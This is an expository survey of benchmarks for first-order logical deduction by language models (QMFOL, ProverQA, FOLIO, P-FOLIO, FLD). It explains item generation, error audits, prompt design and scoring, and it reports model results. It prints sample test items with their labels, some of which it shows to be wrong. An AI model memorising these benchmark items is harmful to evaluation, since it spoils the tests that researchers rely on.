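FLD lets its designer choose the inference rules, the depth and the number of distractors for a whole dataset, but the program assembles each proof at random. *QMFOL*, published in June 2026, trades some of that variety for exact control over the structure of each item. Under each of its rules, anything with certain properties has at least one of certain others. An item's *depth* is the number of rules in a chain, and its *width* is the number of times "and" or "or" appears in those rules.

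The program first builds the chain. For depth 2 it makes N₀ → N₁ and N₁ → N₂, where each N is a property or the negation of one. It then widens the rules one property at a time. Each time it picks a rule at random and adds a new property, either to the left side with "and" or to the right side with "or". Two such additions might give

N₀ ∧ N₃ → N₁
N₁ → N₂ ∨ N₄.

Together, these rules imply a single rule, N₀ ∧ N₃ → N₂ ∨ N₄. Its left side is the conjunction of all the properties that appear only as conditions, and its right side is the disjunction of all those that appear only as conclusions. N₁ drops out because it is a conclusion of one rule and a condition of the other. The program can construct the implied rule this way for any number of rules without searching for a proof, while a model has to work through the whole chain to find it.

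To see how the labels follow, let the two rules be about students:

- Every student who has passed the exam and takes the final course can graduate.
- Every student who can graduate has a job offer or a place in a master's program.

The implied rule is that every student who has passed the exam and takes the final course has a job offer or a master's place. The program adds a fact that settles part of it, for example that every student has passed the exam. This fact shortens the rule to say that every student who takes the final course has a job offer or a master's place. All the hypotheses come from this shortened rule.

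| Label | Further fact | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| True | none | Every student who takes the final course has a job offer or a master's place. |
| False | none | Some student takes the final course and has neither a job offer nor a master's place. |
| Unknown | Every student takes the final course. | Every student has a job offer. |
| Unknown | Every student has a job offer. | Every student takes the final course. |

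The true hypothesis is the shortened rule, and the false one is its negation. The third row is an "unknown" item of the kind described in the previous section, where the premises leave two options open. The last row reverses the direction of the rule. The rule goes from taking the course to having an offer or a place, so having an offer doesn't show that a student took the course.

The derivation is sound, but the form of a hypothesis may reveal its label. In the table, the true hypothesis is an if-then sentence, the false one is a claim that something exists, and the unknown ones are plain "every" sentences. The three items in the paper's examples of model answers follow the same pattern. If it holds across the benchmark, a model trained on such items could learn to predict the label from the form of the hypothesis, as a simple classifier did with the human-written sentence pairs discussed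 earlier. Models without that training don't seem to use this pattern. GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off recognized only 11.9% of the false items.

Distractors in QMFOL are extra rules that share a property with the real ones. One method copies a rule and replaces one of its properties with a new one that appears nowhere else. In the student example, this could give "every student who plays chess and takes the final course can graduate". The copy doesn't affect whether a hypothesis about exams, courses and offers follows from the premises, because in any situation where the original premises are true, we can suppose that nobody plays chess, which makes the copy true as well. The other method links one existing property to one to four new ones in a rule that can begin with "every" or "some".

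The full benchmark uses depths and widths of 5, 10, 15 and 20, with 0 to 20 distractors. Distractors also make the text longer, which might lower accuracy on its own. A test on Qwen3-32B, the model most affected by distractors, compared 20 distractors with a similar amount of irrelevant filler. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 50.4% with the distractors, but only to 75.7% with the filler.

### Letting a language model write the text

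Templates produce sentences such as "the balbriggan is incapable and also will promise strider". Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) wanted more natural text for ProverQA without paying people to write it. In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, they use the prover Prover9 for the logic and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for the English.

The language model first writes a short background story from a name and a keyword, such as "Sawyer" and "elegant". The program then builds the logic, working backward from the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is a statement f₃ that must be true. The program draws a rule at random, say (f₁ ∧ f₂) → f₃, and Prover9 determines that f₁ and f₂ must both be true for the rule to prove f₃. The program then has to support each of these. For f₁ it might draw f₅ → (f₁ ⊕ f₄), where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two". If f₅ is true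 and f₄ is false, f₁ must be true. The program continues until the proof has the desired length, which is one or two steps for easy items, three to five for medium ones and six to nine for hard ones. The benchmark has 500 items at each difficulty level.

Qi and colleagues argue that starting with the premises tends to produce facts that don't belong together. Their example is Sawyer, a poet from Mars who is also a large, fluffy Maine Coon cat. When the proof is built downward instead, the language model only has to find meanings for statements that already have a role in the proof.

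It then translates the formulas into English to fit the story, writing a general and a specific version of each rule. The general version might be "everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both", while the specific version applies this only to Sawyer. The item uses the general version if it agrees with common sense and the specific one otherwise, as in this example. This makes the premises plausible, but it also lets a model use world knowledge, which the random phrases in FLD were meant to prevent.

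Some of ProverQA's distractors are about a different person. Others are closer to the proof, such as a rule (d₁ ⊕ d₂) → f₁ where d₁ is true and d₂ is undetermined. This rule looks like a way to reach f₁, but it can't be applied. The program also shuffles the premises. Removing the distractors raised GPT-4o's accuracy on hard items from 50.0% to 57.4%, and also putting the premises in the order of the proof raised it to 62.4%.

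### What happens to the logic in English

Unlike a language model, a template works the same way in every item, so someone only has to check it once. But the template has to be right. FLD's templates treat "as", "because" and "since" as other ways of saying "if". In ordinary English, "because it rained, the match stopped" asserts that it rained, while "if it rained, the match stopped" does not. The item about the factotum contains the premise "as the factotum will tinge, the balbriggan is a Zinzendorf". On the usual reading, this asserts that the factotum will tinge, but the proof shows that it doesn't, so a careful reader would find the premises contradictory.

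Free rewriting is more likely to change a sentence's meaning, even when people do it. For ParaRules, a part of RuleTaker, crowdworkers put template sentences into their own words. "Alan is round. Alan is blue. Alan is kind." became "Alan, who is round and also kind, tends to be rather blue". Someone who tends to be blue may not be blue now, so a rule about blue people might no longer apply to Alan.

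The changes are harder to predict with a language model, because it generates new wording for each item. It may write "either … or" where the formula means "exactly one", and readers can take that to allow both. A misreading of this kind produced the contradiction about Michelle in the previous section. ProverQA's program computes the label before the language model writes anything, so a mistake in the writing does not change the label, even if the label is then wrong for the English text.

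It isn't clear how much natural wording adds to a test of deduction. Morishita and colleagues trained models on two versions of FLD, one with a single template per formula and a small vocabulary, and the other with up to five templates per formula and a large vocabulary. The models did about equally well, with proof accuracies of 66.8% and 66.4%. But this comparison concerns variety among templates, none of which read like ordinary prose.

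### Translating the text back

QMFOL also uses a language model for the English, but its program checks the result by having the model translate the text back into logic. The steps are as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, receives the formulas and a topic, such as "University" or "Food". It gives every predicate a meaning and writes one sentence per formula.
2. The same model turns the sentences back into formulas.
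3. The prover Vampire computes a label from the new formulas.
4. If the label matches the original, the program keeps the item. Otherwise it returns to the first step, and after a fixed number of failures it discards the item.

This catches many mistakes. Suppose the model reverses the first rule about students and writes that everyone who can graduate has passed the exam and takes the final course. A job offer or a master's place then no longer follows from taking the course, so the item labeled "true" comes back as "unknown" and the program rejects it.

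The check is weaker for items whose intended answer is "unknown", because they have no proof whose loss would change the label. The same reversed rule also breaks the chain in the third row of the table, but the answer is still "unknown", so the item passes even though it no longer tests the intended reasoning. Comparing the new formulas with the original ones, instead of just comparing labels, would catch more of these errors.

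Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the model writes an ambiguous sentence and then interprets it as intended, the item passes the check, though another reader might understand it differently. To estimate this risk, QMFOL reports a manual inspection of 50 random items, which found no inconsistencies. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 6% of the 2,880 items (about 170) were faulty, a random sample of 50 would still contain no faulty items about one time in twenty.

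The check also misses errors that come from the meanings of the words. One item has the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and the hypothesis that no natural number is a Mersenne number. Its label is "unknown". But Mersenne numbers are one less than a power of 2, so they are odd, and anyone who knows this can infer the hypothesis from the premise. The formulas have unrelated predicates for "multiple of 2" and "Mersenne number", and so does the translation back into logic, so Vampire returns the expected label.

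*QMFOL* counts the answer "true" to this item as a mistake because a model should use only the premises. This grading is correct by the definition of entailment. But the instructions for writing the text also require the predicates to be independent of one another, and these two are not, so the mistake is at least partly due to the item. The same kind of outside knowledge seems to explain why DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode scored 77.9% on mathematics and 96.7% on university life, even though both used the same logical structures.

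The check also affects which items end up in the benchmark, because it keeps an item only if a particular model can write it and read it back with the right label. It drops text that the model misreads, even if a person would find it clear, so the remaining text is easier to formalize than ordinary English. Filtering with GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B would have produced a benchmark with different text. In early trials, both models often strayed from the meanings they were supposed to use, and the program had to regenerate many items.

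This selection could favor DeepSeek-V3.2, which both filtered the items and took the test. It finished fourth among eight configurations, but that doesn't rule out a small advantage. The bias would matter more if someone used these items to test translation into logic, because DeepSeek-V3.2 has already translated every item successfully. One remedy would be to have a different model translate the items back, so that each item has to be clear to a model that didn't write it.

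## Stories written by people and annotated in logic

FOLIO reverses the order used in QMFOL and ProverQA. People first wrote English stories, with formulas and labels beside them, and ran a prover only at the end. This gives more natural text, but a formula may not match its sentence, and a label may be wrong because the writer misjudged what follows from the story.

### How people made FOLIO

FOLIO contains 487 stories with about 1,430 hypotheses. It took 980 hours of work, or roughly two hours per story. The writers were students and researchers, mostly in computer science, who had studied first-order logic.

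For 304 of the stories, annotators clicked Wikipedia's random-page link until they found a topic, then wrote a plausible story from scratch. The turkey story is one of these. Most of the hypotheses for these stories need between one and five premises.

Inventing longer arguments this way was slow, so FOLIO's makers, Han and colleagues, based the other 183 stories on templates. They chained syllogisms together, with the conclusion of one serving as a premise of the next, and added "and", "or" and "if". Annotators then replaced the letters with real categories. The story about James and the office workers came from a template, and such stories typically need five to eight premises. One template has these premises:

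- Every M is a P, and every S is an M.
- Everything is either an S or an A.
- Every A is a B, every D is a B, and no C is a B.
- The individual *a* is either a C or a P.

One hypothesis for this template is that *a* is an S, which is correctly labeled "unknown". Another is that if *a* is either a C or a D, it is not either an A or a B. This is labeled "true", but it doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose *a* is the only thing in the world, and it is an S, M, P, D and B but not an A or a C. All the premises hold. Since *a* is a D, the "if" part is true, but *a* is also a B and not an A, so the "then" part is false. The right label is "unknown", and any story written on this template with that hypothesis would have the same wrong label.

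Reviewers then screened the English and found factual errors or biased content in 39.2% of the stories. They rewrote these, often by narrowing a claim, such as changing "all science fiction" to "all science fiction that Dan knows". They also had rules against ambiguity. "Either A or B" always means exactly one of the two, while "A or B", with or without "or both", allows both. The annotators could leave out "or both" where it sounded unnatural, so the reader has to work out what a plain "or" means.

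The formulas had to stay close to the structure of the sentence and not break words down into their definitions. "John is a bachelor" is written as Bachelor(john), without adding that John is unmarried. Reviewers also added premises for common knowledge that the argument needs. If a café is in Soho and Soho is in London, any reader will conclude that the café is in London, but a prover needs a premise that location is transitive.

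Finally, Han and colleagues converted the formulas to run on a small inference engine from a Stanford course, which checked that they were well formed and gave the stated labels. In later checks, many formulas in the released data failed one or the other of these tests.

### How well people do

Han and colleagues also had two groups of native English speakers label the test set. Computer science students who knew first-order logic agreed with 95.98% of the labels. High school and community college students agreed with 61.82%, compared with 38.5% for always answering "true".

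Han and colleagues conclude that doing well on FOLIO requires knowledge of first-order logic. That is plausible, but the groups also differed in age and education, which may explain part of the gap. The scores also don't show what the second group got wrong. Some may have made invalid inferences, and others may have reasoned well about a different question, such as whether the hypothesis was likely. Training in logic teaches people to answer "unknown" when a hypothesis is plausible but unproved.

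### Proofs written by people

For *P-FOLIO*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) had six annotators write proofs for FOLIO's hypotheses, because a label doesn't show the reasoning behind it. In each step, annotators cited one or two premises or earlier steps, wrote the conclusion in English, and named the inference rule. They could not use proof by contradiction or by cases. They could use a rule that wasn't on the standard list only after checking it with a logic program, because some of the rules they invented early on had seemed right but were invalid.

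The proofs have 0 to 20 steps, and about a quarter have more than five. Annotators took five minutes on average for a proof of up to five steps and about an hour for a longer one. They checked each other's work in pairs. They wrote only one proof for each hypothesis, although there are usually several ways to prove it.

One of the longer proofs is about the LaLaurie House. The premises, slightly reworded, are:

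1. No mansion house is in an urban area.
2. Skyscrapers are all in urban areas.
3. Creepy haunted houses are all mansion houses.
4. Buildings that are terrifying on Halloween are all creepy haunted houses.
5. The LaLaurie House is a creepy haunted house or terrifying on Halloween.

The hypothesis is that if the house is either a skyscraper or a creepy haunted house, it is not a mansion house. To disprove it, we can reason that the house is a creepy haunted house (by 4 and 5), so it is a mansion house (by 3), so it is not in an urban area (by 1), so it is not a skyscraper (by 2). This makes the "if" part true and the "then" part false. The annotator's proof has steps numbered up to 14 because it first shows that neither kind of building in premise 5 can be a skyscraper. So the length of a human proof depends on the writer's route as well as the item's difficulty.

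Some steps in the proof also cite the wrong support. Step 6 says that the house "is not a skyscraper or is a terrifying Halloween building". This follows from premise 5 and the earlier result that no creepy haunted house is a skyscraper, but the annotator cites the result about terrifying buildings instead. Step 7 makes the reverse mistake, and a later step cites step 10, which is missing. Everything the annotator claims is true, but a program that checked each step against its citations would reject the proof.

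Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, checked 386 proofs by having the language model o3-mini translate each step into a formula, then using Z3 to test whether the step followed from its cited support. Of the 1,305 steps they could test, 230 (17.6%) did not. But 191 of these did follow from the full set of premises, so the fault was usually in the citation rather than the inference.

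They examined the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning, 11 to o3-mini's translation and 7 to FOLIO's own formulas. In one of the human errors, the premise is that the song "As It Was" is not all of the following: classical music, something Max listens to, and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it is not from the 12th century. That is true of the song, but the premise only implies that at least one of the three descriptions is wrong.

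Only 202 of the 386 proofs (52.3%) passed every test. Most failures were bad citations, missing steps or sentences that o3-mini couldn't express with the available predicates, so the pass rate doesn't measure how well the annotators reasoned. The low pass rate still matters to anyone who grades a model by comparing its proof with the human one, because a model that cites the right premises will sometimes disagree with the reference.

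### How often the formulas and labels are wrong

In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested a system in which a language model translates each story into logic and a prover finds the label. They first dropped 22 of the 204 items in FOLIO's validation set. Four had unbalanced parentheses, ten had different numbers of premises and formulas, and eight had formulas that gave a different label from the stated one. GPT-4 got 21 of the remaining items wrong both with the prover and when reasoning in English, and 16 of those were ambiguous or faulty. Zheng and colleagues later found a wrong premise formula in the training set that may have caused a wrong label, and listed six similar items.

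The most thorough check is an audit from the University of Udine, published in June 2026. Two reviewers trained in mathematics and logic each took half of the validation set, then checked the other's half. In 9.1% of cases they disagreed about whether the original formula was correct, and they settled these by discussion. Brunello and colleagues report that 117 of 275 formalizations (42.5%) were incorrect. Of these, 29 were malformed and 88 were well formed but meant something different from the English.

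The 275 formalizations consist of 202 hypotheses and 73 complete sets of premises. A set has about six sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole set count as wrong. If every wrong set had exactly one wrong sentence, 117 of about 640 sentences, or 18%, would be wrong. The true share is probably higher, because some sets have several errors. In a story about a school club, the reviewers fixed a missing parenthesis, a missing condition and the name "bonne", which a prover treats as a different person from "bonnie".

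When Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on the original formulas, the result differed from the stated label 18% of the time. Bad formulas caused most of these mismatches. In about 2% of cases, the label depended on background knowledge that the story doesn't state. The reviewers corrected the labels of 17 of the 202 hypotheses (8.4%).

The experts' score of 95.98% is surprisingly high given those 17 wrong labels. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels as the validation set, someone who reasoned correctly about every item would agree with only about 92% of the labels. Either the test labels are more accurate, or the experts sometimes made the same mistakes or unstated assumptions as the writers.

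An audit can also find too many errors if the reviewers are too strict. As a control, Brunello and colleagues included 213 translations by logic students that an automatic grader had already accepted, and counted no errors among them. This is weak evidence that the reviewers were not too strict, because they knew that these translations were correct, and because the sentences describe simple arrangements of blocks, whose translations are less open to dispute than those of FOLIO's stories.

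Ni et al. and Ansari and Liza also compared FOLIO's labels with what a prover derives from the dataset's formulas. The rates in the table differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Items checked | Faulty | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olausson and colleagues | 204 validation items | 22 (10.8%) | malformed or missing formulas, or a label mismatch |
| Brunello and colleagues | 275 hypotheses and sets of premises | 117 (42.5%) | formula does not express the English |
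| Brunello and colleagues | 202 hypotheses | 17 (8.4%) | stated label is wrong |
| Ni and colleagues | 203 validation items | 49 (24.1%) | original formulas fail a prover check |
| Ansari and Liza | 763 "true" or "false" items with readable formulas | 354 (46.4%) | formulas do not prove the stated label |

The last figure is so high partly because it leaves out "unknown" items. In FOLIO's story about the chess player Asa Hoffmann, one formula has the predicate IsChessPlayer and another has IsChestPlayer. A prover treats these as unrelated, so any argument that needs both formulas fails, and the result is usually "unknown". The typo then shows up as a mismatch if the stated label is "true" or "false", but goes unnoticed if the label is also "unknown".

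### A conditional in the wrong place

Other errors are harder to spot than a typo. FOLIO has a story about a man named Philip and a Schengen visa, which allows travel in much of Europe. Its first premise is "Some of those who apply for a Schengen Visa get it", with the formula

∃x (ApplyVisa(x) → GetVisa(x)).

It reads "there is an x such that if x applies, x gets a visa", which looks like the English sentence. But a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so anyone who never applied is such an x. Suppose that a thousand people apply, all of them are refused, and one other person stays at home. The English sentence is false, but the formula is true because of the person at home. In general, "there is an x such that if A(x) then B(x)" is true whenever anything is not A. The correct formula uses "and":

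∃x (ApplyVisa(x) ∧ GetVisa(x)).

The mistake is easy to make because "all A are B" does need an arrow, as in ∀x (A(x) → B(x)), where it restricts the claim to things that are A. If "some A are B" is written with an arrow, as ∃x (A(x) → B(x)), anything that isn't A makes it true.

According to the story's other premises, applicants must provide financial guarantees, anyone who must provide them has to request documents from the bank, people who request documents don't close their accounts, and Philip closed his. It follows that Philip didn't apply. That alone makes the faulty formula true, so the formula adds nothing to the other premises.

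The error changes what follows from the story. With the correct formula, someone applied, so someone requested documents from the bank. With the faulty one, that hypothesis would be "unknown". But FOLIO's three hypotheses for this story are all about Philip:

| Hypothesis | Faulty formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Philip got a visa. | Unknown | Unknown |
| Philip applied for a visa and got it. | False | False |
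| If Philip did not request documents or get a visa, he did not apply. | True | True |

Comparing labels cannot reveal this error. The error matters little if a model only has to give the label, but if the model has to translate the story, a correct translation of the first premise will not match the reference formula.

### Sentences with more than one reading

Some sentences have several defensible translations into logic that are not logically equivalent, even when the predicates are already fixed. Brunello and colleagues call these sentences ambiguous and found them in 49 of the 275 FOLIO instances (17.8%). Of those 49 instances, 37 also had an incorrect formula.

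"Some" with a plural noun is a common source of ambiguity. "Some pets are not mammals" may mean that at least one pet is not a mammal or that at least two are not. FOLIO is inconsistent about this. Its formula for "Some chess players are grandmasters" requires one such player, but its formula for a sentence about "some monitors" in a lab requires two different monitors.

"If" can also be ambiguous. "An organization is non-profit if it meets certain conditions" may mean only that the conditions are sufficient, or it may be a definition, in which case every non-profit meets them. The reviewers chose the first reading when the context didn't make the meaning clear.

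They also marked "either … or" as ambiguous, although FOLIO's writers had a rule that it means exactly one of the two. Someone who knows the rule would count fewer ambiguous sentences. But a model taking the test is normally given only the story, so the rule doesn't help unless the prompt explains it.

The problem is worse in MALLS, a collection of about 28,000 sentences and formulas generated by GPT-4. Brunello and colleagues reviewed 100 items from the part its makers had described as human-checked and found 42 incorrect formulas and 51 ambiguous sentences. For example, one sentence means that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula means that every relaxing vacation includes both.

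### Two ways to repair the data

The Udine reviewers corrected formulas and labels separately. They decided what each sentence meant and whether the label was right for the English text. Where a label depended on unstated knowledge, they recorded the missing premise. They then used Z3 to confirm that the new formulas gave the new labels.

The corrections raised measured translation accuracy, the share of a model's formulas that are logically equivalent to the reference. On FOLIO, it rose from 50.9% to 74.2% for Gemma 4 31B, from 48.4% to 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 47.5% to 58.5% for Qwen3-30B. The corrected reference formulas may not account for the whole increase, because the models also received a corrected list of predicates and names to use.

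Such a review is slow, so Brunello and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify which formulas people should check first. Gemma judged each formula, and a simulated reviewer corrected the suspicious ones before the rest. After the reviewer had seen 20% of the FOLIO formalizations, about 90% of the full set were correct, compared with 76% when the reviewer worked in random order. The simulation assumes the reviewer never makes a mistake, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

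Ni and colleagues automated the repair. If the premises are inconsistent or Vampire's result conflicts with the stated label, one language model looks for translation errors and another edits the formulas. They repeat this until Vampire returns the stated label, or until they reach a limit and flag the item for human review.

| | Passed at once | Passed after repair | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set (1,001) | 674 | 23 | 304 |
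| Validation set (203) | 154 | 10 | 39 |

This method can pass wrong labels because the loop stops when the formulas agree with the label, even if the label is wrong. Suppose a writer had labeled "Philip got a visa" false because the writer assumed that nobody gets a visa without applying. No premise says this, so the correct label is "unknown". With correct formulas, Vampire would return "unknown", and the loop would flag the formulas as wrong. Changing the first premise to ∀x (GetVisa(x) → ApplyVisa(x)), which means that everyone who gets a visa has applied, would make Vampire return "false". The item would then pass with a wrong label and a formula that no longer matches its sentence. A human reviewer could instead change the label or state the missing premise explicitly.

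This could have affected only a few items, because the loop repaired just 33 and its instructions focus on faults such as typos and unbalanced parentheses. Ni and colleagues also report possible label errors in 3.8% of the training set and 1.5% of the validation set, so the procedure does find some wrong labels.

Vampire returned the stated label for 75.9% of the validation items without any repair, but these items may contain errors too. An item can pass with a wrong formula, as the visa story would if its labels are the ones in the table above. The refined data is therefore better suited to testing whether a model gives the right label than whether it translates each sentence correctly.

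## Asking a model for the label

In the label test, a model answers true, false or unknown. The score depends on the model, the wording of the prompt (the text the model receives) and how a program reads the reply. *Evaluating LLMs*, a page by EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a shared testing program, warns that minor implementation details often determine a model's score, so results from one team's code rarely carry over to another's.

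### What a prompt contains

Qi and colleagues print their whole prompt for ProverQA. It has these parts, in order:

- a one-sentence description of the task, with the instruction to answer in JSON, a format of named fields that programs can read;
- two worked examples with their answers;
- the premises of the new item;
- the question whether, based on this information, the hypothesis is true, false or uncertain;
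- the three options, lettered A, B and C.

In the direct version, the model returns only a letter. In the other version, it writes its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, in a separate field before the letter. The order matters because a language model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning written after the letter could not influence it.

The prompt doesn't define the three options, so only the worked examples show what they mean, and one of these is faulty. In it, a woman named Paola is either skilled in mathematics or has practical skills, but not both. Other premises imply that she has practical skills, so she is not skilled in mathematics. But another premise says she is "either skilled in mathematics or artistically inclined, but surprisingly, she is actually both". The premises therefore contradict each other, and the example's answer doesn't account for the second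 half of that sentence. The formula behind the sentence was presumably a plain "or", which the language model that wrote the text embellished.

A prompt for FOLIO in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) does define the labels. A hypothesis is true if the given facts and rules prove it, false if they disprove it, and uncertain if they are not enough to do either. The model may not use outside knowledge. All this agrees with the definitions by entailment, but three further instructions do not:

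- The model may apply each rule only once, to prevent loops. Suppose a café is in Soho, Soho is in London, London is in England, and one rule states that location is transitive. Proving that the café is in England takes that rule twice.
- If the reasoning leads to conflicting conclusions, the answer is "uncertain". In first-order logic, contradictory premises prove everything.
- When rules mention "some objects", the outcome is "often uncertain". This is a hint about which label is likely, and it may well help on FOLIO. On QMFOL, where the printed false hypothesis begins with "there exists", it could steer a model to the wrong answer.

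The true/false/unknown prompt in *InspireDebate* (2025), a paper on automated debating, has a subtler problem. If the hypothesis is a conditional, the model is supposed to treat its "if" part as a premise. This is a sound way to prove a conditional, but not to disprove one. If we assume that Tom is a member and derive that he votes, we have proved "if Tom is a member, he votes". But suppose the only premise is that no member votes. Assuming that Tom is a member, we derive that he doesn't vote, so the hypothesis looks false. The conditional is still true if Tom isn't a member, so the correct label is "unknown".

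For FLD, Morishita and colleagues gave the models ten worked examples and asked for "a step-by-step thought". They repeated the test with ten different sets of examples, which reduces the influence of any one set. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses a stricter prompt for FLD and ProofWriter. The model must write six to ten numbered steps, cite the support for each, and end with a fixed line that contains either "PROVED" or "DISPROVED". If the line is missing, the program rejects the reply and tries again. The prompt doesn't offer "unknown" as an answer, so a model can't answer an "unknown" item correctly, and on the other items a blind guess is right half the time instead of a third of the time. Scores from this prompt therefore can't be compared with three-way scores on the same benchmark.

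| Benchmark | Prompt from | Permitted answers | Reasoning | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | Morishita and colleagues | proved, disproved, unknown | step by step | proof and label |
| FLD | *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* | proved, disproved | 6–10 steps with citations | fixed last line |
| FOLIO | *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* | true, false, uncertain | a reasoning path | one word |
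| ProverQA | Qi and colleagues | A, B or C | none, or free text | JSON field |
| QMFOL | *QMFOL* | true, false, unknown | explanation in steps | one word |

### Examples, steps and formulas

Worked examples usually help a little, but not reliably. On FOLIO, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that eight examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 53.1% to 58.3%. On ProverQA, Qi and colleagues compared five examples with two. When the models answered directly, the extra examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on hard items from 42.8% to 51.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 46.2% to 43.8%. With 500 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points, so GPT-4o's drop may be due to chance. The largest change was in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 46.6% to 64.4% on easy items. Three more examples can't teach much logic, so they probably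 helped by clarifying the task.

Asking for a chain of thought has a larger effect, though it shrinks as the items get harder. Averaged over the seven models that Qi and colleagues tested, it added 12.9 points on easy items, 8.4 on medium ones and 3.9 on hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.4 points on the hard items. Qi and colleagues suggest that something other than the ability to write out steps limits the models on hard items. Accumulated error is one possible cause. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes two steps correctly 81% of the time, but eight steps only 43% of the time.

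A prompt can also supply formulas in place of English. Hitachi's *Formal Logic Deduction* project recommends EleutherAI's program for testing models on FLD, and the program's *FLD* tasks include a version in which the facts and the hypothesis are logical formulas. Comparing the two versions should show how much of a model's difficulty lies in reading the sentences. Han and colleagues made this comparison on FOLIO:

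| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.3% | 64.2% |
| Formulas | 57.9% | 64.0% |
| Both | 57.8% | 65.2% |

They conclude that the formulas are useful extra information for GPT-4. The evidence is thin, since the gain of one point amounts to two or three of the 226 test items. Removing the English made almost no difference, which suggests that reading the sentences was not the main obstacle for these two models. However, many of FOLIO's formulas are faulty, and the errors may have cancelled out a real benefit.

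### Scoring three-way answers

A program has to turn each reply into one of the three labels before it can score it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, a 2024 paper on testing practice, explains that this is hard because people and models can express one idea in many ways, and the best tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. For example, a program that searches for the word "unknown" will miss the reply "The premises leave this open", which means the same thing. Lettered options and fixed last lines avoid most such cases, but they also test whether the model follows the format. In the FLD tests, the small model LongAlpaca-13B got only 21.2% of the labels right. Repeating any one label would have scored 33.3%, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer.

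Interpreting a score also requires a baseline. Guessing at random among three labels gives 33.3% on average. If one label is more common than the others, always choosing it scores higher, and this *majority baseline* is the fairer comparison. FOLIO's test set has 87 true, 78 false and 61 unknown items, so always answering "true" gives 87/226, or 38.5%. LLaMA-13B, an early open model, scored 33.6%, about the same as random guessing and below the majority baseline. In QMFOL, the three labels are equally common, so both baselines are 33.3%.

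Accuracy alone doesn't show which labels a model confuses. For that we need a table of correct labels against the model's answers, called a *confusion matrix*. This is the one for GPT-5.4 on QMFOL with reasoning switched off:

| Correct label | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 77.1% | 0.2% | 22.7% |
| False | 0.4% | 11.9% | 87.7% |
| Unknown | 7.6% | 0.4% | 92.0% |

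The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks because, as the last column shows, the model answered "unknown" to about two thirds of all items. It was therefore bound to be right on most of the items where "unknown" was correct.

The *F1 score* corrects for this by combining two quantities. *Recall* is the share of items with a given label that the model identified, and *precision* is the share of its answers with that label that were correct. F1 is their harmonic mean:

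F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For "unknown", recall is 92.0%. Since the labels are equally common, precision is 92.0 / (22.7 + 87.7 + 92.0), or 45.5%, and F1 is 60.8%. For "false", precision is 95.2%, because the model rarely gave that answer when the label was different, but recall is 11.9%, so F1 is only 21.1%. The average of the three F1 scores, called *macro-F1*, is 55.1%, about five points below the model's accuracy of 60.3%.

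### Results from GPT-4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

GPT-4's results on FOLIO are old, but they show where it had difficulty. It scored 64.2% with eight examples, 68.9% with a chain of thought, and 69.5% with the most common answer from several sampled chains. It did much better on the stories that annotators wrote from scratch (75.4%) than on those built from templates (53.1%), which need longer arguments.

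GPT-4 also leaned toward "true". It got 54.0% of the false and unknown items right, which implies about 80% on the true ones. In one story, the premises are that butterflies have thin antennae, that a moth is not a butterfly, and that *Cerura vinula* is a moth. GPT-4 accepted the hypothesis that *Cerura vinula* does not have thin antennae, although the premises don't rule out a moth with thin antennae. Han and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's wrong answers and found that in about 65% of them the model had failed to build a long enough chain of reasoning. Another 25% contained an invalid step, and 5% came from using common sense as a shortcut.

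ProverQA, published in 2025, was harder for the models of its time. On the hard items, with two examples and a chain of thought, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.4%, Mistral Large 52.2% and GPT-4o 50.0%. Faulty items may account for some of the lost points. The hard item that Qi and colleagues print as a sample asks whether a dog named Buster is loving. Buster is obedient, and he is "either obedient or playful, but not necessarily both". The official proof infers that he is not playful and, since he is playful or loving, that he is loving. But "not necessarily both" allows him to be both, so a careful reader would answer "uncertain" and be marked wrong. One sample isn't enough to tell how common such items are.

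In June 2026, *QMFOL* reported results for six reasoning models and two models with reasoning switched off. Each model gave one answer per item.

| Model | All items | True items | False items | Unknown items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 97.4% | 99.4% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2% | 98.1% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 90.9% | 99.1% | 90.3% | 83.2% |
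| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 98.0% | 67.5% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 76.2% | 83.5% | 68.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5% | 70.9% | 52.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.3% | 77.1% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

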